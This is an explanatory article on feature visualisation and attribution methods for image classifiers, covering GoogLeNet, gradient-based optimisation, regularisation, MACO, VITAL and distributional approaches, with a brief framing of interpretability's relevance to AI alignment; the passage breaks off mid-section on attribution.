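# Feature visualisation, the building blocks of interpretability, and why they matter for AI alignment

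## What are the parts of a neural network that need explaining?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. It produces a picture of the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to help people infer what that part detects. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the technique in detail for networks that recognise images. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined such pictures with estimates of how much each part of a network contributes to its output, so that a person could follow a single decision from the photograph to the label. Both articles appeared in the online journal Distill and belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what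 happens inside a trained network.

Two uses for such explanations recur in the literature, debugging and alignment. Debugging means finding and repairing a particular fault in a model. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of what one of their networks had learned about dumbbells. The pictures included a muscular arm, and the researchers suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without one. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A system can fail at this and still look faultless in training. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues point out that a bad way of making decisions may do harm only in circumstances that the training never produces. Whether looking inside a network helps with alignment as well as debugging is a strategic question that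 is hard to judge before knowing what the methods do.

### A network that names what is in a photograph

Both Distill articles study GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It takes in a photograph and returns a label.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people have sorted by what they show. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly competition used a smaller set of 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions, and from then on 120 of the 1,000 categories were breeds. That probably explains why dogs appear so often in the pictures that researchers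 later produced from networks trained on these photographs.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. GoogLeNet's winning error of 6.67% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. A single network with a single crop had an error of 10.07%, which is the fairer figure here because interpretability researchers study a single network.

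GoogLeNet is an old network, and later ones classify images more accurately. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error on the task at about 5%, and lists later contest winners at 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", not for its accuracy, and said they did not yet know why the neurons seemed so. Much of what follows therefore comes from a network that researchers picked partly because it was easy to interpret. Their methods also run on other networks, but the results there may be less clear.

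Each step of the computation is simple. A photograph enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through 22 layers with weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one value influences another. The network has about 6.8 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations change from one photograph to the next.

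Training sets the weights. The developers feed in a labelled photograph, measure how far the output is from the correct label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over the whole training set many times. Nobody programs the network to detect ears or wheels. If a neuron in the middle of the network ends up detecting ears, that is because detecting them helped to get the labels right, and nobody has recorded that it happened. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what such neurons detect.

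At the far end, the last layer computes 1,000 numbers, one for each category. These are the logits, and one can read each of them as the evidence that the network has gathered for its category. A final formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. If S<sub>c</sub> is the logit of category c, then its probability is

P<sub>c</sub> = exp(S<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(S<sub>k</sub>),

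where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose there were only three, with logits of 5 for Labrador retriever, 3 for beagle and 1 for tiger cat. The softmax gives the Labrador a probability of about 87%. Now lower the beagle's logit from 3 to 0 and leave the others alone. The Labrador's probability climbs to about 98%, although the evidence for a Labrador has not changed at all. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into this when they tried to draw a category. An image can score a high probability merely by suppressing the rivals, so they worked with the logit instead, and the pictures came out better. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the same experience, but they leave open whether suppression is the true reason or whether the softmax is just awkward to optimise through.

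### The cube of activations

Everything between the pixels and the logits needs explaining. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. A detector for floppy ears, for example, uses the same weights in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Each layer's activations therefore form a box of numbers (the Distill articles call it a "cube", though its sides are unequal), with two axes for position and a third for the detector.

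The layer that Szegedy and colleagues label inception 4d, and the Distill articles label mixed4d, is roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Its cube measures 14 by 14 by 528. The 14 by 14 grid is a coarse map of the photograph, with neighbouring positions 16 pixels apart, and the layer runs 528 detectors at each position. Of these, 288 combine values from a patch of three by three positions, 64 combine values from a patch of five by five, and the rest either use a single position or follow a step that pools neighbouring values. The network stacks their outputs to form the cube. During training, Szegedy and colleagues also attached a small extra classifier to this layer and another to 4a, hoping to push the middle of the network towards features that distinguish categories, and they discarded both classifiers afterwards.

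One can slice the cube in more than one way, and each slice has a name. In the notation of *Feature Visualization*, a colon means "all values along this axis":

| Slice | Notation | What it holds in mixed4d |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | [x, y, z] | 1 number: one detector at one position |
| Channel | [:, :, z] | 196 numbers: one detector at all 14 × 14 positions |
| Vector at one position | [x, y, :] | 528 numbers: all the detectors at one position |
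| Whole layer | [:, :, :] | 103,488 numbers |

Suppose the photograph shows a Labrador on a lawn and one of the channels detects floppy ears. That channel is a map of 196 numbers that shows where the floppy ears are, with high values there and values near zero over the lawn. A neuron is a single entry in the map, such as the floppy-ear detector at the third row and fifth column. The vector at that position shows what the layer detected there. It contains the ear detector's output and those of 527 other channels, some of which may be active for fur or for the edge of the head.

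The literature uses these terms loosely. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) often says "neuron" when it means a channel, since most of its images were optimised for whole channels. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. It is safer to keep the terms separate. A unit is any single part of the network whose response can be measured, such as a neuron or a channel. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear. Whether units and features match one to one is an empirical question, and *Feature Visualization* reports a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

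Labels such as "floppy-ear detector" also come from people, who add them after the fact. Several channels in GoogLeNet fit this label, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues report that these channels appear to differ slightly in the droop and length of the ear they detect and in what surrounds it. They prefer pictures partly because the label omits these differences.

### The gradient

Nearly every method in this field relies on the gradient, a concept from calculus. For each input to a function, the gradient gives how fast the output would change if that input increased slightly and the others stayed fixed.

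Imagine a neuron that receives just two pixels, with brightness p and q, and whose activation is

a = max(0, 3p − 2q).

Suppose the first pixel's brightness, p, is 0.6 and the second's, q, is 0.4. The neuron's activation is then 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. Raising p by 0.1 increases the activation to 1.3, a rate of 3. Raising q by 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.8, a rate of −2. The gradient at this point is therefore (3, −2), so the quickest way to increase the activation is to brighten the first pixel and darken the second in a ratio of 3 to 2.

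The gradient depends on the input, and describes the network's behaviour only near that input. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, the sum inside the brackets is −1.0, so the neuron outputs zero. Small changes to either pixel leave the output at zero, so the gradient there is (0, 0). A deep network has thousands of neurons that can switch on or off in this way between the pixels and the output, which limits what anyone can conclude from a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues express this formally by approximating the score near a given image with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The approximation may become less accurate further from the image.

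What makes gradients practical is backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output through the layers and finds the rates for all 150,528 input values in a single pass. Researchers can put the result to quite different uses, depending on what they hold fixed:

- In training, they hold the photograph fixed and move the weights so as to reduce the error.
- In feature visualisation, they freeze the weights and move the image so as to raise a unit's activation. One step from the point (0.6, 0.4), adding a tenth of the gradient, leads to (0.9, 0.2), where the activation is 2.3 instead of 1.0. Many such steps, with safeguards that the method turns out to need badly, make a picture.
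- In attribution, they move nothing. They take the photograph and the weights as they are and read off how much each part mattered.

For attribution, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply each activation by its rate. In the example, the first pixel contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, which add up to the neuron's activation of 1.0. The sum is exact because the toy function is linear around that point and has no added constant, whereas in GoogLeNet the same calculation gives an estimate.

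### Two questions

The field began with two questions, which correspond to the uses of the gradient just described. Feature visualisation tries to find what a unit responds to, and attribution tries to find what caused the network to give a particular output for a particular photograph. The terminology took a while to settle, and *Feature Visualization* notes that some earlier authors called attribution "feature visualization".

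Simonyan and colleagues gave the clearest early illustration of the difference, doing both in the same paper with the same derivative. They first started from a blank image and followed the gradient to find a picture that scored highly for a chosen category, such as goose. The result doesn't depend on any particular photograph and shows what the network has learned about the category in general. They then took a real photograph, computed the gradient of the category's score once, and coloured each pixel by how strongly the score responds to changes in that pixel. The resulting saliency map describes only that photograph. They used such maps to locate objects in the competition's localisation task, even though the network had been trained only on labels.

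Each answer leaves out what the other supplies. A picture of a floppy ear, if reliable, shows that a unit detects floppy ears, but that unit may not have influenced the label the network gave a particular dog. A saliency map marks the pixels around the dog's head as important but does not show whether the network found an ear, fur or the outline of a skull there. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* under the same title, wrote that being told "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means nothing even to an expert.

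### From 2009 to 2018

The underlying idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. Nguyen and colleagues trace the whole approach to this work. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to artificial networks, where one can compute the preferred image instead of searching for it. Its method, called activation maximisation, started from random pixels and followed the gradient, but was used only on handwritten digits and patches of 12 by 12 pixels. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers. The same year *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) approached attribution without a gradient,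 by covering parts of a photograph and observing how the output changed. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced tools that produced clearer pictures and displayed a network's activations live from a webcam. In June 2015 Mordvintsev, Tyka and Olah (then an intern) published *Inceptionism* at Google. They generated images of categories from noise, and also amplified whatever a chosen layer had detected in ordinary photographs, until clouds turned into birds and dogs. Two weeks later they released the code in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), and it became a small art movement. The two Distill articles returned to the scientific question behind those images. The 2017 article moved from whole layers to individual units and visualised every channel in GoogLeNet. Olah and Satyanarayan write that it still lacked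 a way to tell how those units affect what the network does in practice, and they offered the 2018 article as a first attempt to provide one.

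## How do you draw what a unit responds to?

Feature visualisation repeats one small calculation many times. It begins with an image of random pixels, computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It does the same with the altered image, for hundreds or thousands of steps. If X is the image and a(X) the unit's activation, one step is

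X ← X + ε · ∂a(X)/∂X,

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. This is the activation maximisation of Erhan and colleagues, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still writes the rule in the same form.

The rule alone has no stopping point. If a unit computes 3x + 4y from two inputs, doubling both inputs doubles the activation, so the search could keep raising the activation by brightening the image, without revealing anything about the pattern. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among images of a fixed length, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. After each step, they scaled the image back to the average length of the training examples.

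Suppose the input's length must be 1 and the search starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient of this unit is (3, 4) everywhere. Adding a tenth of it gives (1.3, 0.4), which has a length of about 1.36. Scaled back to length 1, this is about (0.96, 0.29), and the activation there is about 4.04. Two more steps bring it to 4.56 and 4.80. The highest possible value is 5, at the point (0.6, 0.8), which is the unit's weights, 3 and 4, divided by 5. Erhan and colleagues point out that the ideal input for the weighted sum of any first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so one can look at the weights instead of searching.

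There is no such shortcut for deeper units. Their activation can have many separate peaks, and following the gradient leads only to a nearby one. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images per unit and found, to their surprise, that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. They also tested each pattern on the other units in the layer, and it mostly activated the unit it came from. Their networks were small, though, and drawing what units respond to has turned out to be much harder in large image classifiers.

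### Choosing what to maximise

The quantity to maximise need not be a single neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists five objectives, where n is the layer, x and y the position, z the channel and k the category:

| Objective | Formula | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, z] | A pattern that one detector responds to at one position |
| Channel | layer<sub>n</sub>[:, :, z] | A pattern that one detector responds to, at every position |
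| Layer (DeepDream) | layer<sub>n</sub>[:, :, :]² | Anything that strongly activates the layer |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | Evidence for a category |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | Evidence for a category relative to all the others |

The layer objective squares each unit's activation, a. The slope of a² is 2a, so the units that are already most active get the strongest push, which is why DeepDream turned clouds into birds.

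The channel objective tends to cover the image with copies of the same thing, because every pixel lies near the centre of some neuron's field of view. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes the opposite problem with the neuron objective, where large areas of the image barely affect the neuron but nothing marks them as unimportant. To fix this, the paper gives each pixel an adjustable opacity, fills the transparent parts with a different random background at every step, and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Areas that don't matter to the neuron then become transparent.

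Maximising a category's logit gives better pictures than maximising its probability, and the three-category example from the last section shows how this could happen. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 for Labrador, beagle and tiger cat, a small increase in the Labrador's logit raises the Labrador's probability by about 0.115 per unit, and a small decrease in the beagle's logit raises it by about 0.102 per unit. An optimiser maximising the probability therefore gains nearly as much by erasing beagle features as by adding Labrador features, whereas one maximising the logit gains only by adding Labrador features.

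The rival explanation was that the softmax is hard to optimise through. *Feature Visualization* reports trying an equivalent formula, based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, that is usually easier to optimise. It seemed to work no better than the raw probability, which is some evidence against the rival explanation, though informal.

Maximising probabilities still has an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises the hartebeest logit is likely to excite the unit for impala, another antelope, perhaps even more strongly, so the image may miss what distinguishes a hartebeest. Maximising the probability prevents this. *Feature Visualization* also says that probabilities can be a principled objective once something else keeps the image realistic.

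### Why the plain method produces noise

The procedure rarely produces anything recognisable when run on a modern classifier without further safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues give an example using the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier. The search succeeds in that the final image strongly activates the unit and the network labels it a bell pepper, but to a person the image looks like coloured static.

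The static consists mostly of high frequencies, meaning brightness that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but it traces an important part of them to two common operations, strided convolution and pooling. A strided convolution moves its window several pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls inside two windows and the others fall inside only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the windows, so some pixels receive systematically larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. Pooling, which condenses several neighbouring values into one, also leaves such a pattern. Each of these layers adds its own checkerboard, and the combined pattern ends up in the image during the search. The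 networks that Erhan and colleagues studied had neither operation, which may be one reason their pictures came out clean.

The network itself is a second part of the explanation. Starting the same calculation from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that looks almost unchanged but that the network labels an ostrich. Such images, called adversarial examples, show that networks respond to patterns that people hardly see and that photographs almost never contain. The noisy pictures are therefore accurate in that the unit does respond to them, but they are of little use for finding out what it responds to in photographs.

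### Penalties and random shifts

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective, so that the search maximises a(X) − λR(X), where λ sets the weight of the penalty R(X). A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for static and small for smooth areas. Another penalises extreme pixel values. The search can also blur the image slightly at every step, which has nearly the same effect as penalising each frequency in proportion to how high it is. All of these also weaken real edges, since an edge is a sharp change between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which blurs smooth areas but mostly preserves edges, helps a little.

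Random transformation instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that excite the unit under all these changes can build up. A fine checkerboard can't build up, because moving it by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, whereas an ear moved by one pixel still looks like an ear. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

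### Painting with waves instead of pixels

The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization*, by its own account, leaves the objective alone and changes the variables. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations that span the whole picture down to ripples a pixel or two wide. The search can adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and an inverse transform turns them back into an image for the network. If z holds the adjustable numbers, w a fixed scale for each wave, and F<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse transform, then

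X = F<sup>−1</sup>(w · z).

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of the energy is in the broad waves. The scale w is large for broad waves and small for fine ripples. A step of a given size in z therefore changes the broad waves much more than the fine ripples.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. The neuron in the last section had an activation of 3p − 2q for pixels p and q. Following the gradient with a step of 0.1 raises p by 0.3 and lowers q by 0.2, which drives the neighbouring pixels apart. Suppose we keep the same neuron but write the pixels as p = u + v/10 and q = u − v/10, so that u is their shared brightness and v sets the difference between them. The gradient is 1 with respect to u and 0.5 with respect to v. The same step of 0.1 now raises p by 0.105 and q by 0.095. The activation still rises, though by less, and the two pixels change almost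 together.

Mathematicians call variables of this kind decorrelated, because knowing one does not help predict another. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training photographs and removes them with a further change of variables.

Changing the variables can change the picture even when the objective stays the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that each peak of the objective has a region around it from which the search will climb to that peak, and that new variables enlarge some regions and shrink others. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this happens in practice or the search just reaches the same peak sooner. Searches over pixels were still improving when the researchers gave them exponentially more steps, which suggests that they are only slower. But the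 wave variables seemed to reduce the noise with all other safeguards switched off, so they probably also change which peak the search finds.

Both recipes remain in use, now often on the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent each of a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and uses random transformations, a total-variation penalty and a penalty on large pixel values. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises Fourier coefficients that are scaled down more at higher frequencies.

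### Learned priors and what they conceal

The remedies so far encode simple facts about photographs, such as that they are mostly smooth. Statisticians call such assumptions a prior. The method that Nguyen and colleagues describe learns the prior from data. It first trains a generator, a network G that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into a realistic image. The search then adjusts h instead of the pixels to maximise a(G(h)). Every candidate image comes from the generator, so the search cannot produce static.

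The resulting pictures look far more like photographs than any others of their time, but nobody can say with confidence which parts excite the unit. If the picture for a "candle" unit shows a candle on a table, the table may be there because it excites the unit or because the generator learned to put candles on tables. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the generated images had little variety and resembled the nine real photographs that excited the unit most.

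*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale. At one end is an unconstrained search for an image, which depends only on the network and yields adversarial noise. At the other end, the researcher generates no images and instead searches a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors lie in between, in that order. Methods nearer the dataset end give more realistic pictures, but those pictures are more likely to include things that merely accompany what the unit detects.

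Dataset examples are useful because they are real, easy to obtain and free of artefacts. They can also include photographs that activate a unit only moderately, whereas optimisation usually gives a single extreme. Their weakness is that objects often appear together in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of a bird on a branch. The unit may detect birds or branches, and if every bird in the collection sits on a branch, looking at the photographs can't show which.

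Optimisation can show whether a unit responds to a bird or to the branch it sits on, because the search starts from noise, which contains neither. If only the bird excites the unit, the gradient pushes the pixels towards a bird and not towards a branch. This amounts to an experiment on the network, since the researcher changes the input and measures the response, whereas looking through photographs is only observation. The argument gets weaker with every prior added, because a prior that encodes birds sitting on branches will add the branch. The search also only shows what excites the unit in the kind of image it can reach, and the same thing may not drive the unit in ordinary photographs.

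### Getting more than one picture

A unit may respond to several things, and a single picture shows at most a few of them. *Feature Visualization* generates several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Rerunning the search from new noise does not help much, because the runs often produce similar images.

The difficulty is to define "different" so that moving the same ear to another corner does not count. The article borrows a measure from artistic style transfer, the technique of repainting a photograph in the manner of a given painting. For each image it computes the Gram matrix of a layer, whose entry for channels i and j is

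G<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, i] · layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, j].

The entry is large when both channels are active at the same positions. If a fur channel and an eye channel always fire together, their entry is high wherever in the image that happens, because the sum runs over all positions. The matrix thus records which things appear together and ignores where they are. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b:

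C<sub>diversity</sub> = − Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> vec(G<sub>a</sub>) · vec(G<sub>b</sub>) / (‖vec(G<sub>a</sub>)‖ ‖vec(G<sub>b</sub>)‖).

Here vec flattens a matrix into one long list of numbers, and the fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which equals 1 when they are proportional. Because of the minus sign, the search scores higher when the images are less alike, while the ordinary objective still requires each one to excite the unit.

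The diversity term can correct a wrong guess about what a unit detects. The single optimised picture for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a contains eyes and edges that curve downwards, so one could reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all have the texture of fur, which suggests that the unit detects that texture instead. The researchers checked this second guess against photographs that activate the unit and found it broadly right. One of the photographs shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

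The first guess was wrong even though the picture was genuine, so a single visualisation is a poor basis for naming a unit. But the diversity term can bring in unrelated objects, such as stray eyes, because it rewards pictures for being different, and it doesn't divide things as a person would. For example, one unit in mixed5a responds to balls, and its diverse pictures show several types of ball without cleanly separating footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

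Sets of diverse pictures can also show which changes to an image have little effect on a unit's response. Cadena (2018) used them to measure this in two classifiers trained on the same task. Units in the low and intermediate layers of ResNet-50 were far more sensitive than those of VGG-19 to phase, which is roughly the exact position of a pattern's light and dark bands.

When several runs give different pictures, researchers have to choose which to show. Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest activation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, argues against that rule. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the run with the highest predicted activity did not produce the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing by eye from several runs. But a researcher who expects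 a face will tend to choose the picture with a face in it, so publishing all the runs would be safer.

### Fixing the mix of frequencies

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but less well on later networks. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) to draw all 1,000 ImageNet categories from a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. On average, the pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, which they did not see with older networks such as VGG. They suspect that in very deep networks the gradient favours fine ripples so persistently that the scale w no longer suppresses them, however many random transformations one adds.

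Their method, MACO, removes the possibility altogether. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. In the notation of complex numbers the waves are r·e<sup>iφ</sup>, with magnitudes r and phases φ. MACO sets r to the average over a large set of photographs and never changes it. The search moves only the phases:

φ* = argmax<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>τ</sub>[ a( τ( F<sup>−1</sup>( r·e<sup>iφ</sup> ) ) ) ],

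where τ is a random transformation and E<sub>τ</sub> the average over such transformations. Every image the search can produce has the frequency mix of an average photograph, so it needs no penalty and no λ. People recognise objects mainly by phase, as earlier experiments on perception had shown, and so the part left free is the part that matters most for recognition. MACO adjusts half as many numbers as the 2017 method and uses only two random transformations, added noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image.

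Other networks also classify MACO's pictures more accurately. When Fel and colleagues drew categories from a version of ResNet, a separate VGG16 classifier assigned the intended category to 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of those from the 2017 method. Later work has adopted MACO as a component, including *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses it to draw what jointly activates the neurons that contributed most to a prediction.

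Making the pictures more realistic still lowers the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures moved further from real photographs of the category. They also acknowledge that the constraint limits what MACO can show. A network may rely on something that photographs rarely contain in that form, and showing it may require an unusual mix of frequencies. For example, a unit that detects fine regular stripes would respond best to an image made almost entirely of one frequency, which MACO cannot produce.

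### Matching real activations

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image that produces typical activations rather than the highest one. They object that maximising activation encourages repetition, since an image with twenty ears usually scores higher than an image with one.

VITAL starts from a set of reference photographs. To visualise a category, it uses random photographs from that category, and to visualise a unit inside the network, it uses the cropped patches that excite the unit most. The method records how the activations in each channel of several earlier layers are distributed over these photographs, then adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution.

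VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them and pairing values of the same rank, highest with highest and so on. For example, a channel with four positions might have activations of 7, 9, 8 and 6 in the generated image and 0, 5, 1 and 0 in a reference photograph. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 5, 1 and 0, and the loss is the average squared difference, here 37.5. Reducing the loss means keeping the strong response at one position and removing it from the other three, because the photograph contains the feature only once. The loss does not depend on where in the image the feature appears.

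If the animals in the reference photographs stand on grass, an image made to match the photographs' activations will contain grass, even if the unit doesn't respond to it. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. This attribution method passes the unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier units. In one of their examples, the patches for an ear detector strongly activate both an ear channel and a background channel in an earlier layer. Only the ear channel has high relevance, so the background mostly disappears from the image.

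The improvement in appearance is large. ResNet-50 assigned the correct category to 99.9% of the pictures VITAL made for it, 29.4% of those from MACO and 21.3% of those from the 2017 method. The low figures are surprising for methods that maximise the category's logit directly, but they fit the warning about hartebeests and impalas, because a picture with a high logit for one category can have a higher one for another.

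In VITAL's basic version for categories, however, the loss contains no term for the category's own logit. The category affects the picture only through the choice of photographs, so the picture shows what the network's layers respond to in photographs of, say, zebras, and that may include features that don't affect the zebra output. For units inside the network, the relevance weights link the picture to the unit, but the picture is then only as trustworthy as the attribution method. On the scale from noise to dataset examples, VITAL is close to the dataset end.

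### Describing a feature by a whole distribution

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a feature by how the distribution of natural images would change if we gave more weight to images that activate it. The paper argues that looking for a single best image is the wrong approach.

Let p(X) be the probability of an image among natural images and s(X) the activation of the feature. Consider all the distributions q under which the average activation reaches some target. Zhou and colleagues choose the one closest to p, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. The solution has a simple form:

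q(X) = p(X) · exp(β·s(X)) / Z.

The number β grows with the target, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 90% of images contain no dog and produce an activation of 0, 9% show a dog at a distance and produce an activation of 2, and 1% are close-ups of fur and produce an activation of 4. The average activation is 0.22. With β = 1, the shares become 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%, and the average rises to about 1.66. With β = 2, the close-ups make up about 84%. Samples from q include both the images that activate the feature most and those that activate it moderately, in proportions that depend on how strongly each kind activates the feature and how common it is.

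In this framework the older methods are extreme cases. Maximising a(X) − λR(X) finds the single most probable image under a distribution in which the penalty R stands in for p. In high-dimensional spaces the most probable point can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, but that sequence almost never occurs, and typical sequences have about sixty heads. An image whose every pixel has been pushed towards higher activation may be unrepresentative in the same way. Searching a dataset for images above an activation threshold has a different fault. Many of the images found lie only just above the threshold, so a small change to it can replace much of the evidence.

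To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of the noise at a time. At each step, their method estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate, and uses it to adjust the image. Earlier methods steered diffusion models with text prompts, which limited them to what a prompt can express. Many features have no obvious description in words, so Zhou and colleagues steer with the activation itself. They tested the method on features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, at activation levels similar to those MACO reached. In a small blinded study, raters found the new method's images clearer than MACO's.

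The old objection to learned priors applies here too, since a diffusion model is a far stronger prior than any penalty. But the formula keeps the prior and the feature separate. Setting β to zero removes the feature's influence and leaves the diffusion model's own images, which can be compared with samples that include the feature, as far as the sampling is accurate. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior built on natural images may miss evidence that matters to the model being studied but looks unnatural. Their method is also slower than optimisation and needs more memory.

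Researchers have begun to apply feature visualisation to diffusion models. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) follows the gradient of a feature inside such a model, but starts from an image the model generated with that feature turned up. This makes a recognisable result more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the picture was already in the starting image.

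## How can the pieces be combined to explain one decision?

A picture of what a unit responds to doesn't show whether the unit affected the label of a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addresses this problem using a photograph of a puppy next to a kitten. GoogLeNet has a category for each animal, Labrador retriever and tiger cat. At the layer mixed4d, the network represents the photograph as 103,488 activations. An explanation has to reduce these to something a person can read without losing whatever decided the label.

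### A dictionary of pictures

The layer mixed4d has 528 numbers at the position covering the puppy's ear, each identified only by its index. A semantic dictionary pairs each number with the feature visualisation of its channel and sorts the pairs with the largest numbers first, so the list might begin with pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and some fur. The example in the blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has four pictures. *Visualizing Weights* later used the same technique to label the connections between units.

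Pictures work better than words here because some features have no name. The article's example is the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which anyone would recognise. A network may also learn features that match no human idea. Pictures also make it useful to examine how one hidden unit affects another. Researchers could already compute this, but without pictures the result would only relate two index numbers.

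The dictionary's four pictures omit the other 524 channels at that position. Each picture also shows what its channel responds to in general, which may not be what activated it here. This is a risk in mixed4d, where *Feature Visualization* found neurons that react to several unrelated concepts as well as detectors for dog snouts.

One can also draw the whole vector at a position as one picture. Doing this at every position in mixed4d gives a mosaic of 14 by 14 tiles. The article scales each tile by the length of its vector, because a weak response would otherwise look as prominent as a strong one. Mosaics from successive layers show edges, then textures, then ears, snouts and legs. But each tile blends hundreds of detectors, so the reader can't tell them apart.

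### Dividing up the output

To estimate a unit's influence, the article uses the product of activation and gradient from the earlier two-pixel example. With y for the output and a<sub>i</sub> for the activation of unit i, the unit's share is

s<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> · ∂y/∂a<sub>i</sub>.

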